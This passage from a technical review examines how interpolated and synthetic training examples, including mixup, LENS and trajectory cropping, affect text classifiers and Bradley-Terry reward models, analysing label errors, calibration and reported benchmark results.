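| Yahoo, 1 per class | 47.7% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| Yahoo, all 5,000 | 69.1% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| TREC, 1 per class | 36.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
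| TREC, all 4,906 | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| AG News, 1 per class | 70.1% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| AG News, all 5,000 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Plain mixup helped on all three datasets with one, five or ten examples per class. With all the data, it hurt on all three, though the losses are small compared with the variation between runs. With one example per class, almost nothing constrains the classifier, so an interpolated label can help even if it is only a rough guess. With thousands, the real data already constrains much of the space between examples, and interpolated labels are more likely to conflict with it.

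This is consistent with the finding that mixup starts to do harm sooner when there is less data. Liu and colleagues studied how long a network can train before the errors dominate, and a network trained on a small dataset can benefit a lot from mixup before that point.

In inversedMixup, LLaMA reads each generated sentence and assigns it a single type, which becomes the final label in place of one set by the mixing weights. Kong and colleagues found that these labels gave higher accuracy than mixup's soft labels. The complete method beat plain mixup in every setting in the table, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The advantage was statistically significant in five of the nine comparisons with one, five or ten examples per class. Not all of it comes from relabeling, since the method also trains on complete sentences instead of averaged vectors.

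Using GPT-4o as a stronger labeler did not improve the results further. Accuracy barely changed on Yahoo. On AG News with one example per class, accuracy was 69.4 percent, down from 77.7, though results there varied by about seven points between runs.

### Could the decoder cause the intrusion?

LLaMA acts as a decoder here and produces a fluent sentence from any embedding. If a mixed embedding lies where no text would fall, LLaMA still produces a question of some type. Decoding could therefore create some of the intrusion that Kong and colleagues observed.

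Some of their results suggest that decoding loses information even without mixing. A sentence that LLaMA reconstructed from an unmixed embedding was about as similar to its original as two different sentences of the same class were to each other. So the decoder usually preserved the general topic or type but could change the details.

Decoder quality also had a large effect on accuracy. When Kong and colleagues did not refine the adaptor, the classifier did worse with the generated sentences than with no synthetic data in all 12 settings they tested. On AG News with one example per class, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 56.4 percent. The rule for mixing embeddings was the same, so poor decoding can apparently turn mixtures into harmful training examples.

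A control experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers could decode unmixed embeddings and have GPT-4o label the resulting sentences. Any change of type would then come from the decoder. They could also embed each sentence decoded from a mixture and measure its distance from the mixed embedding. If the distance is large, the sentence's type is weak evidence about the mixed embedding.

The cause of the intrusion hardly matters for a classifier trained on the decoded sentences, because the new label describes the classifier's actual input. It matters a great deal for a scoring head trained directly on mixed embeddings, because a label for the decoded sentence fits the vector only as well as the sentence does. Relabeling also needs a judge for every synthetic example, and computed vectors are attractive because their labels don't need one.

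## Do these effects carry over from class labels to pairwise preferences?

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the results on classifiers only partly carry over. Oversampling a rare class inflates its predicted probability, but a comparison between two answers has no rare class. Interpolated labels can still be wrong, even if the true reward is linear in the embedding, because the Bradley-Terry loss passes rewards through a logistic function. The calculations in the next four parts are this reference's own and are derived from the loss, not from experiments.

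### Balancing the data

A linear scoring head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the head computes r = w·φ + b, where φ is an answer's embedding, the margin between answers A and B is

r(A) − r(B) = w·(φ_A − φ_B).

In a classifier, balancing the classes adds ln k to the log odds, and the model fits this shift mainly by changing its constant b. A pairwise comparison uses the difference between two rewards, so b cancels and changing it has no effect.

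Whether a pair is labeled "first answer preferred" or "second answer preferred" also depends only on the order in which the answers are stored. Swapping them reverses the difference vector and flips the label, so the loss stays the same. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a dataset that always puts the preferred item second, so every label is 1. A reward model learns as much from this dataset as from a shuffled one, whereas a classifier could learn nothing useful from examples that all have the same label.

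Copying whole comparisons is fairly safe because it doesn't change the share of annotators who prefer A to B in any given pair. Suppose 5 percent of the comparisons concern medical questions, and a developer copies them until they make up half the data. A reward model that could fit every pair would predict the same probabilities as before. But a real reward model can't fit every pair, so the copies shift its weight toward features that matter for medical questions and away from features that matter elsewhere.

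Copying can reverse a ranking even when every label is correct. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 90 percent and A to C 60 percent. No scores fit all three percentages, because the first two imply that A beats C 93 percent of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, B gets the highest score, since it wins 65 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent. Adding enough copies of the A–B comparisons gives A the highest score instead.

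Such patterns can arise when preferences depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who is asking. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that, in this case, training on evenly drawn pairs ranks answers by their average win rate. The paper's own experiments trained language models to predict outcomes and drew most of the candidates from the model's own predictions. The learned order differed from the order by average win rate in 107 of 153 conditions.

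The harm from oversampling returns if a developer selects comparisons by which kind of answer won. Suppose annotators prefer refusing a risky request to complying with it in 80 percent of comparisons. If the developer copies the other 20 percent until both outcomes are equally common, the odds that refusal wins fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which lowers the score of refusals by 1.39 points (ln 4) relative to compliance.

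Balancing classes can also distort the predictions of models that learn from single answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, study reward models trained on a separate rating for each answer. A developer might also train a classifier to detect rare rule violations. If violations make up 5 percent of the data and the developer balances the classes, the predicted odds rise 19-fold, as in the earlier calculation for rare classes. Two answers with true risks of 1 and 5 percent then get predictions of 16 and 50 percent. Their order is still right, so the developer can still pick the less risky answer. But subtracting the predicted risk from a helpfulness score would penalize the second answer by 34 percentage points more than the first, when the true difference is 4.

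### Averaging preference labels

A developer can apply mixup to comparisons by averaging the difference vectors of two pairs, along with their labels. Suppose the true reward is linear in the embedding, which is the most favorable case for interpolation. If the two pairs have margins of 4 and 0, an equal mixture has a margin of 2, and the true probability that its first answer wins is σ(2) = 0.88. The two original probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, so the mixed label has an expected value of 0.74, which corresponds to a margin of only 1.05.

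| Margins of the two pairs | Share of the first pair | True probability | Averaged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 and 0 | 50% | 73% | 69% |
| 4 and 0 | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| 4 and −2 | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| 6 and −1 | 25% | 68% | 45% |

The error arises because the logistic function flattens at large margins. It is negligible for pairs that annotators find hard to judge and large when one pair is clear-cut. In an equal mixture, the averaged label is never further from 50 percent than the true probability, which makes the model less confident. With unequal weights, the averaged label can favor the wrong answer, as in the last row.

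Averaging the margins instead of the probabilities would give the right label, but most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which isn't enough to determine the margin.

With mixup, the order in which a developer stores the two answers also matters, although it makes no difference in ordinary training. If the preferred answer always comes first, every label is 1, so averaging two labels also gives 1 and mixup doesn't soften them. In the example with margins of 4 and 0, the mixture gets a label of 1 instead of 0.74, which makes the label too confident rather than not confident enough. Shuffling the answers within each pair before mixing avoids this.

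### Copying a preference label

Other methods, including LENS, change the embeddings and keep the annotator's label. Suppose again that the reward is linear, and that the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's. Moving the preferred answer's embedding halfway toward the rejected answer's cuts this margin to 1. The true probability that it wins falls from 88 to 73 percent, but its label is still "preferred". Moving it only a tenth of the way does less harm, because the probability falls only to 86 percent.

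Real labels are all-or-nothing too, but they are right on average, since they favor the weaker answer as often as annotators choose it, which is in 12 percent of pairs with a margin of 2. The halfway move cuts the margin to 1, where annotators would choose the weaker answer in 27 percent of pairs, but the copied labels still favor it in only 12 percent. A linear head trained only on the moved pairs would fit these labels by doubling its margins, and would then predict that annotators choose the stronger answer in 98 percent of the original pairs. If every real pair has a margin of 2 and the developer adds one halfway copy of each, the best fit increases the margins by 29 percent and predicts 93 percent for the real pairs instead of 88.

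A stretch like this leaves the ranking of answers intact, and temperature scaling on real comparisons can undo it. A curved reward causes a worse error, which recalibration cannot fix. If the score is 6 at the preferred answer and 4 at the rejected one but dips to 2 halfway between them, the preferred answer moved to that midpoint is worse than the rejected one, and the copied label is wrong.

### Mixing answers to different prompts

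Annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the data do not determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. Suppose the good and bad answers to a hard question score 1 and −1, and those to an easy question score 5 and 3. If we subtracted 4 from both scores for the easy question, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well.

Now suppose we make a synthetic pair from the good answer to the hard question and the bad answer to the easy one, and label the good answer as preferred. This label contradicts the original scores (1 against 3) but agrees with the shifted ones (1 against −1). No annotator compared these two answers, so we can't tell from the data which set of scores is right.

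Training a scoring head to give easy questions lower scores may harm best-of-n selection, even though best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. The head applies the same weights to every embedding, so it may learn to penalize a feature that easy questions share with good answers elsewhere, such as simple wording.

The same ambiguity affects mixtures of single answers. An equal mixture of the two good answers scores 3, which gives a margin of 4 over the bad answer to the hard question and 0 over the bad answer to the easy one. An equal mixture of the two bad answers scores 1, and the margin between the two mixtures is 2 because the levels of the two prompts cancel. Averaging difference vectors always mixes the good and bad answers with the same weights, so it is safer than mixing answers one at a time.

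### How well calibrated are reward models?

Softer labels are more useful if reward models are overconfident without them. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages overconfidence when each pair has a single label, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Increasing a correct margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of these models, in which preference probabilities converge to 1, and adds a penalty to limit the margin's growth.

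In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) directly measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in this benchmark has four answers, one of which is correct. They turned each model's four scores into probabilities and compared these with how often the answers were correct. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect.

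The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence matches correctness less closely there. They compare probabilities with a known correct answer, not with the share of annotators who prefer it. They leave open how poor calibration affects a language model trained on the scores.

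A single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step for uses such as safety filters. Skipping this step can cause large errors. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* treated the scores that minimize the loss as outcome probabilities, and those scores assigned an average of 37.9 percentage points to outcomes that never occur.

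### Random errors in preference labels

Preference data contain many doubtful labels even without synthetic examples. Pan and colleagues used a tool to find suspicious labels in five datasets. It flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent of HelpSteer, 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP. A flag does not prove a mistake, since careful annotators would split 60 to 40 on two answers with a margin of 0.4.

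If annotators flip each label at random with probability ε, an answer with a true probability p of winning appears to win with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Random flips move every probability toward 50 percent but don't change the ranking as long as ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.2, for example, a true probability of 88 percent becomes 73 percent.

Correcting for flipped preference labels requires only one number, the flip rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The corrected loss is 1 − ε times the ordinary loss minus ε times the loss with the label reversed, all divided by 1 − 2ε.

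The flip rate may differ between the two labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such noise is equivalent to random flips at the average rate, because swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps its label. In the paper's example, the first answer is better in 80 percent of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but get half of the rest wrong, which is equivalent to a random error rate of 10 percent.

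Reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above. Accuracy was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 percent with half and 72.2 percent with three quarters. It fell to 53.2 percent, close to chance, when all the labels were random.

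Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that randomly flipping preference labels does little harm when the preferred and rejected cases are well separated in embedding space and data are plentiful. For poorly separated data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 at 40 percent.

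Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B directly on statements about two kinds of behavior. Accuracy fell sooner on statements about removing safety precautions than on statements about an unusual kind of trade. The average embeddings were 5.1 apart for the safety statements and 18.3 apart for the trade statements.

### Errors tied to a region of feature space

Suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong and the better answer in every pair has a true 88 percent chance of being preferred. If the errors are random, that chance appears to be about 80 percent for every pair, and the model still ranks the answers correctly. If all the errors fall on pairs containing one kind of answer, and those pairs are a tenth of the total, the chance appears to be 12 percent for those pairs. The model then ranks them backward and the rest correctly. More data with the same errors only reinforces the wrong ranking.

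The equivalence that Nishimori and colleagues prove does not cover this case, because their flip rates do not depend on what the answers contain. They mention an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Shuffling the answers would not remove that bias, because GPT-4's answers keep their style in either position.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random label errors with errors tied to features in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on pairwise preferences, using a method designed to filter out random errors. With 10 percent of labels wrong, errors tied to features did more harm than random ones in 83 percent of comparisons.

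Which labels were wrong sometimes made a large difference. On a running task with 30 percent of labels wrong, the average return was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model to separate. These figures are averages of only five runs, which varied widely.

Errors tied to features can also be milder than random ones. When Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images of a pole being balanced, it got 45.8 percent of the comparisons wrong. The resulting policy reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where the choice hardly matters. By contrast, pairs that a reward model cannot yet separate may differ greatly in true quality, which could explain why errors on them did much more damage.

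A small but consistent skew in preference labels can mislead a language-model reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 training comparisons. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 percent of the time, which justifies a reward margin of just 0.18. Yet reward models trained on this data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed mainly in jargon.

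To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature is marked as worse. Average disagreement across five features, including length and vagueness, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Unlike the correction for random flips, this method requires knowing which features the model overvalues.

A similar contrast appears when a language model is trained using an automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but accepting any answer that contained the word "python" drove accuracy almost to zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. However, one model in the survey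 collapsed when 30 percent of its rewards were randomly flipped.

Interpolated labels are more likely to be wrong in some regions of feature space than in others, because the errors depend on the margins of the original pairs, the distance between those pairs and the curvature of the reward. Filters may have trouble finding these errors. Pan and colleagues propose a filter that drops examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples, but a synthetic example takes its label from the real examples it lies between, so it will usually agree with its neighbors even when it is wrong.

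## Have synthetic feature vectors improved learned rewards?

At least one method, LENS, has improved a reward model with synthetic embeddings. It perturbs compressed embeddings and keeps the annotators' labels. This made a reward model trained on 1,000 human comparisons much better at picking the best of 16 answers. Two simpler ways of computing synthetic embeddings had no clear effect or did harm. The LENS experiments did not measure calibration or include reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the model's probabilities are reliable or how accurate its scores remain under heavier optimization. In simulated robotics, interpolation helped learned rewards only a little.

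### How LENS makes a synthetic comparison

Tao and colleagues start with the embedding that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produces for a prompt and its answer, a list of 4,096 numbers. They train a variational autoencoder on these embeddings, which consists of two small networks. The encoder compresses an embedding to a code of 16 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from the code. The encoder outputs a bell-shaped cloud of possible codes for each embedding instead of a single point. The loss for one embedding is

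reconstruction error + β · KL(cloud ‖ standard normal distribution).

The first term keeps the rebuilt embedding close to the original. The second measures how far each cloud is from a standard normal distribution. Minimizing it pulls the clouds toward the same region, which leaves fewer gaps between them.

The preference labels enter in two places. The encoder has one final layer for preferred answers and another for rejected ones, and an extra term lowers the loss when the two clouds of a pair move apart:

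total loss = average autoencoder loss − γ · average distance between the preferred and rejected clouds.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one cloud has to move to cover the other. Tao and colleagues use β = 1 and γ = 0.1.

The method makes a synthetic embedding by encoding a real one as 16 numbers, adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 to each number, and decoding the result. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, a typical code is about 4 from the origin and the noise moves it by about 0.4. The method generates several noisy codes for each answer and keeps the most likely ones, those nearest the center of the answer's distribution. This filter uses only the codes, so it could keep a plausible code that decodes to an embedding no text could have.

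Each synthetic embedding takes the label, preferred or rejected, of the answer it came from. The pairing rule matches every preferred embedding, real or synthetic, with every rejected one. Taken literally, the rule also pairs answers to different prompts, which no annotator compared. With one synthetic copy of each answer, 1,000 comparisons would give 4 million pairs (2,000 × 2,000). Pairing only within each prompt would give 4,000, which matches the fourfold augmentation in the experiments. deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, a guide to the published code, lists a step that generates noisy sample pairs, which is consistent with pairing within prompts but doesn't establish it.

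Pairing answers across prompts would train the scoring head to score every preferred answer above every rejected one, whatever the question. Training would then resemble classifying single answers as good or bad. Some labels could be wrong even before any noise was added, because a rejected answer to an easy question may be better than a preferred answer to a hard one.

### Results on best-of-16 selection

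Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a scoring head with 256 hidden units on the real and synthetic pairs. Llama then wrote 16 answers to each test prompt, the head picked one, and a separate reward model, Skywork, scored the pick. Researchers call a model in this role a gold reward model because its scores stand in for true quality.

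The table gives the average gold score when the training set grows to two, four or eight times its original size. Without extra pairs, the scoring head reached 1.43 on HH-RLHF and 0.78 on TL;DR.

| Source of the extra pairs | HH-RLHF, 2× | HH-RLHF, 4× | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, training the whole language model | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| New text, training only the head | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.11 |
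| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| Draws from a normal distribution | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| LENS | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 1.48 |

Direct noise increased the number of pairs by the same factor and left the score almost unchanged, so the improvement can't be mainly due to the head training for more steps on a larger training set. Drawing embeddings from a normal distribution, without an autoencoder, made the head worse with every doubling. This is direct evidence that badly placed synthetic embeddings can cause a reward model to learn errors.

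Increasing the number of real comparisons from 100 to 1,000 raised the gold score from 0.68 to 1.43, and eightfold augmentation with LENS added about the same amount. But LENS did not make up for a very small dataset, since fourfold augmentation of 100 comparisons raised the score only to 0.93. LENS still beat training without synthetic data at every dataset size tested, up to 50,000 comparisons.

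The text-based methods in the first two rows had better labels than a developer with 1,000 comparisons could usually get. Tao and colleagues labeled the new answers with a reward model trained on the complete dataset of more than 100,000 comparisons, then paired the answers it ranked highest and lowest. Such pairs are mostly clear-cut, so the head may have learned little from them about close calls. LENS also beat text-based synthesis with five other language models, including Gemma 2B (0.64 against 0.55) and Qwen 2.5 14B (2.05 against 1.74).

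These scores show that LENS improved the ranking of answers, as judged by another reward model, but the top-ranked answer can still be poor. In one of the paper's examples, the post is about whether a housing rule in Portland is a law or a guideline. The head trained with LENS picked a summary that ends in a stray fragment, "Stuff to do." Its gold score was −0.8, compared with −2.3 for the summary picked by the head trained without LENS.

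Tao and colleagues also tested whether the better ranking leads to a better language model. They had Llama write 16 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, then fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model picked. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model fine-tuned on LENS's picks won 61 percent of the time, and the model fine-tuned on the text-based method's picks won 39 percent. Their gold scores were 1.96 and 1.62. The experiment had no control without synthetic data, so it ranks the two methods but doesn't show how much either one helped. It also used a single round of selection, which optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

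### Where the gain comes from

LENS is sensitive to its settings. The next table shows gold scores on HH-RLHF with fourfold augmentation when Tao and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. They report a score of 1.96 for the standard version in these tests and 1.94 in the main results.

| Version | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Standard LENS | 1.96 |
| Noise variance 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 1.63 |
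| Noise variance 1 | 1.51 |
| β = 0.1 instead of 1 | 1.48 |
| β = 5 | 1.23 |
| Separate autoencoders for preferred and rejected answers | 1.35 |
| One autoencoder with no label-specific layers | 1.47 |
| No synthetic data | 1.43 |

With too little noise, the synthetic embeddings are nearly copies, as SMOTE's points are when neighbors are close together. Noise with a variance of 1 is as spread out as the distribution that training pulls the codes toward, so a noisy code keeps little information about its original answer. Two of the versions did worse than training without synthetic data.

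Removing the label-specific layers lowers the score almost to the level without synthetic data, so most of the gain depends on them. LENS may therefore do more than slightly perturb each embedding. If the same answer is preferred in one comparison and rejected in another, the two layers can give it different codes, which decode to different embeddings. Each synthetic embedding contains some information about its label, in whatever direction the autoencoder has learned to associate with good answers.

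The synthetic pairs make that direction easier for the head to learn, which helps if the direction is right for real answers. If it is wrong, the head can still fit the pairs by detecting which layer produced them, without learning anything useful about answers. Tao and colleagues suspect a related problem at γ = 0.5 and above, where performance fell. They suggest that the preferred and rejected codes are then so far apart that the synthetic pairs become too easy.

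The main results use the settings that did best in these tests, and both sets of experiments use gold scores, so some of the advantage may come from tuning, as it did in the SMOTE benchmarks. The lead over direct noise is probably too large to come from tuning alone, but a developer with 1,000 comparisons and no gold reward model would have trouble finding good settings.

### Does the theory guarantee correct labels?

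Tao and colleagues prove two theorems about LENS. The first concerns whether a synthetic pair keeps the order of the real pair it came from. Let e⁺ and e⁻ be the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and ê⁺ and ê⁻ their synthetic versions. With high probability,

r\*(ê⁺) − r\*(ê⁻) ≥ r\*(e⁺) − r\*(e⁻) − 2L_r(L_g t + ε)^α.

Here r\* is the reward function with the lowest average loss on real comparisons among all those the head could represent. In the proof, the noise moves a code by at most t, the decoder stretches this movement by at most a factor L_g, and imperfect reconstruction adds at most ε. The constants L_r and α limit how much r\* can change over that distance. The bound has a factor of 2 because both scores can change.

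With 16 numbers in a code, a noise variance of 0.01 and a probability of 95 percent, t is 0.64. The paper gives no estimates of L_r or L_g, so the size of the guaranteed margin is unknown. It reports an average reconstruction error of 0.83, but the theorem requires the maximum. If r\* could change by one point per unit of distance (L_r = 1 and α = 1), an error of 0.83 would by itself reduce the margin by 1.66 points.

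Tao and colleagues therefore also checked the order empirically, using a reward model trained on 100,000 real comparisons in place of r\*. The average margin was 2.86 for the real pairs and 2.64 for the synthetic ones, and 93.9 percent of the pairs kept their order. By this measure, LENS introduces a little label noise.

The check is less informative for synthetic embeddings far from the data, because real comparisons determine r\* only where real answers lie. If all real embeddings again lie on a ring of radius 1, the reward functions x and x + 5(1 − x² − y²) are identical on the data, since the bracket is zero there. They have the same loss on real comparisons, so both could be the best possible reward function. At the center, however, the first gives a score of 0 and the second a score of 5. Fitting a model to real comparisons can't determine which score is right, even with 100,000 of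 them. If the rewards are smooth, such functions must nearly agree close to the ring, so the 93.9 percent is good evidence only if the synthetic embeddings stay near real ones. The gold scores are stronger evidence for LENS because they measure its effect on the ranking of real answers.

The second theorem is about whether synthetic data reduces a reward model's error, measured as its average loss on new comparisons minus that of r\*. With N real comparisons and no synthetic ones, the error is at most C√(D/N), where C is a constant and D is approximately the number of coordinates in an embedding. If synthetic data makes the training set k times larger, the upper bound becomes

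C√(D/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) · B · N^(−p).

The first term shrinks as k grows. The second is the bias from synthetic examples that do not follow the real distribution. It falls as N grows, because the autoencoder gets better with more data. With unlimited synthetic data, only B · N^(−p) remains, so synthesis can lower the bound only if

B · N^(−p) < C√(D/N).

Tao and colleagues estimate that p = 0.26, B = 5.63 and C = 0.24. With these values, the left side falls more slowly than the right as N increases, so the condition holds only for datasets with fewer than about 66 comparisons. The published proof reverses the inequality at this step and concludes that *more* than 66 comparisons are enough. For the 1,000 comparisons in the main experiment, the left side is 0.93 and the right side is 0.49, so the theorem doesn't predict any benefit.

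The theorem is consistent with the experiments because it compares two upper bounds, and the actual errors could be in the opposite order. It also concerns the loss, whereas best-of-16 selection depends only on how the model ranks answers.

### A possible sign of overconfidence

The estimates of B and C are indirect evidence about calibration. Tao and colleagues obtained the estimates by fitting curves to the measured losses of reward models trained with and without LENS, on up to 50,000 comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, the fitted curves give an error of 0.49 without synthetic data and 0.81 with twofold augmentation. The augmented models therefore seem to have had a higher loss on real comparisons, even though they were better at choosing answers.

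Overconfidence would produce this combination, because scaling up all the margins raises the loss on misjudged pairs without changing the ranking. Copied preference labels can scale margins up like this. But the evidence for overconfidence is weak, because an excess loss of 0.81 would make the augmented models worse than guessing. A model that gives every pair a 50 percent chance has a loss of only 0.69. The curves may instead fit poorly at that size.

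Tao and colleagues do not report a calibration error or a Brier score, though either would be easy to compute on held-out human comparisons. Until someone does, developers can't assume that LENS improves predicted probabilities as well as rankings.

### Interpolated rankings for simulated robots

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) applies mixup to learned rewards more directly. It trains simulated robots to imitate an expert without telling them what the expert is rewarded for. A reward network learns to score the expert's behavior above the robot's, and the robot's policy learns to obtain higher scores. Training alternates between the two, so the reward network keeps learning from the robot's latest behavior.

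The network learns to give a score of 0 to every state in the worse of two behaviors and a score of k to every state in the better one. Sikchi and colleagues add mixtures of the two. A trajectory is a recording of a robot's successive states. If τ_i is the worse trajectory and τ_j the better one, they compute

τ_λ = λτ_i + (1 − λ)τ_j, with the target score (1 − λ)k.

At k = 10, a mixture of one quarter robot and three quarters expert has a target of 7.5. Each pair has five such mixtures, and in most experiments their targets are unevenly spaced, with bigger steps near the robot's own behavior.

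Sikchi and colleagues point out that the mixtures are guaranteed to be in the right order only if the expert's true reward is linear in the state features. For example, if a robot runs almost as well as the expert but is half a stride behind, the average of their trajectories has legs that hardly swing. That motion would be useless, but its target score is between those of two good runs.

Two versions of the complete method reached 94 and 97 percent of the expert's performance on a simulated humanoid, where the best earlier method reached 78 percent. But Sikchi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the new loss, the range of the scores and the schedule of updates, and describe the contribution of the interpolated rankings as relatively small. Interpolation made learning faster and less variable, and mixing whole trajectories worked better than mixing randomly chosen states.

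On two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robotic hand, the robot failed with interpolated rankings. It succeeded when Sikchi and colleagues gave the reward network ten real trajectories ranked by the true reward. They explain that interpolated rankings can only make the reward easier to optimize, whereas real ones add information about behavior the robot has not yet tried. On the door task, the real rankings still helped after the researchers flipped 60 percent of the comparisons at random, probably because the expert's recording still showed what success looked like.

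These results may overstate how safe interpolation is for language models. If the reward network scores a strange motion too highly, the robot soon tries it, and the network then learns to rank it below the expert's. Even with these corrections, Sikchi and colleagues say that their method did not learn robust, reusable rewards. A language model's reward model often stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't learn to correct such mistakes.

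### Keeping mixtures close to real experience

Whether mixing helps a robot depends heavily on which examples are mixed. In *Continuous Transition*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied this with rewards from the simulator, so their results concern training the policy, not learning a reward. They average each transition (the state, action, reward and next state from one step) with the one that follows it, including the rewards. Consecutive states are usually similar, so the mixture is likely to be close to something the robot could really experience.

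Lin and colleagues also check how realistic the mixtures are. They train a small network on real transitions to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. If its error on a mixture differs much from its average error on the two original transitions, the mixture probably violates the simulator's physics. The method then lowers α, which controls the mixing weights, to bring the mixtures closer to real transitions.

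Combined with a standard learning algorithm, the method raised the average return after 200,000 steps on all four simulated bodies, for example from 5,512 to 8,218 on a running cheetah and from 1,029 to 2,767 on a four-legged "ant". When Lin and colleagues mixed randomly chosen transitions instead, performance fell on most tasks, and the cheetah learned much more slowly than without mixing. Drawing the mixing weights uniformly, without the check, helped less than the full method but still beat ordinary training. Choosing close partners therefore seems to have mattered more than adjusting the weights.

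*Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Zhang and Guo, 2021) reports that random mixing, combined with deliberately altered images, helped agents play unfamiliar video game levels.

Embeddings of separate answers have no order in time, so there is no direct equivalent of consecutive transitions, and a small dataset may not contain close neighbors to mix instead. The check is easier to adapt, because a second autoencoder, trained on a large amount of ordinary, unlabeled text, could measure how unusual each synthetic embedding is. This would need no new human judgments and, unlike the filter in LENS, would test the decoded embedding itself. No experiment described here has tried it on a reward model.

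### Cropping real behavior instead

Reusing parts of real examples is a safer way to get more from each comparison. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of 60-step clips of a simulated robot. It crops each clip in a pair to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps and keeps the original label. The two stretches have the same length because the model adds up the rewards of all the steps in a clip.

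Every state in a cropped clip occurred, so cropping does not create off-manifold states. The label can still be wrong, for instance if the crop removes the moment when a robot falls, but each crop keeps at least three quarters of the clip, so this should be uncommon. When Park and colleagues varied the range of crop lengths, cropping helped at every setting, though slightly less with the widest range than with the next widest.

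They compared cropping with two methods that change the states themselves, using 100 comparisons on a walking task. Cropping helped most. Multiplying the states in a clip by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less, and adding random noise to them made the robot perform worse than it did with no augmentation. Combining cropping with either of the other methods did no better than cropping alone. Direct noise also did not help the reward models of Tao and colleagues, which scored text instead of movement.

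SURF also uses the reward model to label new pairs of clips, and it trains only on labels the model predicts with at least 99 percent confidence. With both techniques, a robot learned from 400 comparisons to open a window about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the same underlying method needed about 2,500 comparisons without them. Cropping and self-labeling each helped when used alone, so cropping accounts for only part of the saving. A program made all the comparisons using the true reward, so the tests did not include the mistakes and disagreements of human annotators.

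Cropping is harder to apply to written answers. Removing the last lines of a mathematical solution may remove the mistake that made annotators reject it, and a story without its ending may no longer be the better of the two. But cropped text is readable, so a developer can ask an annotator or another model whether the label still holds. An embedding from LENS can't be checked this way unless someone first turns it back into text.

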